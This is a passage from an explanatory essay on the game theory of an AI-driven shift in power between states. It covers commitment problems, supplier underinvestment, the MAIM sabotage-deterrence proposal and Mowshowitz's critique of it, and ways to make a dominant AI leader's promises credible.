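By next year, the leader's AI will have cut the rival's chance of winning to 10%. Fighting would then be worth only 15 to the rival (10% of 300, minus 15), so the leader would not have to offer more than 15 for all the later years combined. To make waiting worthwhile, the leader would have to give the rival 170 this year, but only 100 is available, so the rival attacks.

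The leader and the rival would both be better off if the leader could promise the rival all of this year's 100 and another 100 later. Each would get 200 instead of 185. But the rival knows that the leader will be able to cut the second 100 to 15 next year.

Monteiro and Debs point out that shifts in power this large and rapid have been very rare. If AI progress is as fast as Kokotajlo expects, it could produce one. The rival would still have to expect the shift, and a government that doubted the predictions about AI would see no reason to fight.

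Suppliers have a milder version of the same problem, since they can respond by building less but not by starting a war. If investing I in a memory factory produces output worth 20√I, an owner who expects to lose 40% of it to the leader will invest 36 instead of 100. Output falls to 60% of what it would have been, even if the leader never intended to take anything. The shortage might then give the leader a reason to seize what there is.

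### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes using threats to stop any state from getting that far ahead. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert interference or cyberattacks and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. The paper argues that something like this will happen by default, because the largest training projects need facilities too big to hide.

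Under the plan, governments would make the arrangement more stable by building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and by agreeing on which projects were acceptable and which threatened everyone else. AI-assisted inspections would help them check the projects. Governments would also keep chips and advanced models away from terrorists and make more chips at home.

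The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, finds the proposal worth preparing for but doubts that it describes what would happen by default. Each government would have to believe that its rivals took superintelligence seriously, would notice a bid for it, and would dare to attack. States have often failed to act against much clearer dangers. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Superintelligence has no test explosion to show that a rival has crossed the threshold, so leaders could keep convincing themselves that it hadn't.

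He also questions how much sabotage would achieve. Human saboteurs become less useful as AI does more of a project's work and checks it for errors, and a determined state can improve its cyber defences. A successful attack might delay a project by only a few months, which would cancel a two-month lead but leave most of a two-year one. Missiles would do more damage, but they could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

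Suppose a leader thinks its rivals have an 80% chance of noticing its bid, a 50% chance of attacking if they notice, and a 60% chance of stopping the project if they attack. It would then put the chance of being stopped at 24%. Most governments would not accept that risk for an ordinary gain, but some might accept it for permanent dominance.

Under nuclear deterrence a state retaliates after an attack, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first, based on a judgement about what a rival's computers will soon be able to do. That judgement could be wrong, because a leader that had bought every chip legally and meant to keep trading might look the same from outside as one preparing to dominate. Rivals might attack either, in which case they, rather than the leader, would be the ones to turn from trade to force.

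### Making the promise hold

Payment in advance reduces how much the leader has to promise. In the earlier example, the declining rival needs 170 this year but can get only 100. If the leader also handed over lasting assets worth 70, the rival could wait. But a stronger leader could take back land or data centres next year, so it would have to pay in things the rival could use up or defend. The kind of money matters too. Japan had contracts for Dutch oil but lost the oil when another government froze Japan's dollars.

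Shares in the leading project give suppliers and rivals some of its future gains, but they are weak protection against seizure. A supplier that owned 10% of the leader would recover only $10 of every $100 the leader took from it, and only if the leader obeyed the courts. Shared control of physical assets is harder to ignore. If South Korea hosted a fifth of the leader's compute, it could shut those machines down when the leader threatened its memory factories. But the leader would have to accept the risk of a shutdown while it was still strong enough to refuse.

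The leader's dependence on its suppliers restrains it even without an agreement, but only until it can replace them. Suppliers can't easily tell how close the leader is to doing so, but they can slow its progress by keeping their latest designs and most skilled staff at home. They could also keep the leader's AI out of their research, but Leicht warns that they will probably need such AI themselves, so refusing it would probably hurt them too.

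Outside enforcement works if others can penalise whoever breaks a promise. Monteiro and Debs argue that trade institutions such as the World Trade Organization have helped keep the peace by increasing the penalty a powerful state faces for singling out a weaker one. They acknowledge that institutions could have the opposite effect if they helped the powerful state organise others to exclude its rival. The allied controls on chipmaking equipment are closer to this kind of exclusion, whatever their other merits. No institution can enforce anything against a leader that has become stronger than all the other members combined.

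The leader could also grow more slowly or share enough of its AI that others keep up. In the same example, suppose the rival's chance of winning a war falls from 50% to 40% by next year instead of to 10%. Fighting next year would then be worth 105 to the rival, so the leader would have to offer it at least that much for the later years. The rival would need only 80 this year, out of the 100 there is to divide. Peace becomes possible even if no one trusts the leader's word, because the rival remains strong enough to insist on its share. The leader would have to give up much of its advantage, and its rivals would need some way to check that it wasn't secretly moving faster.
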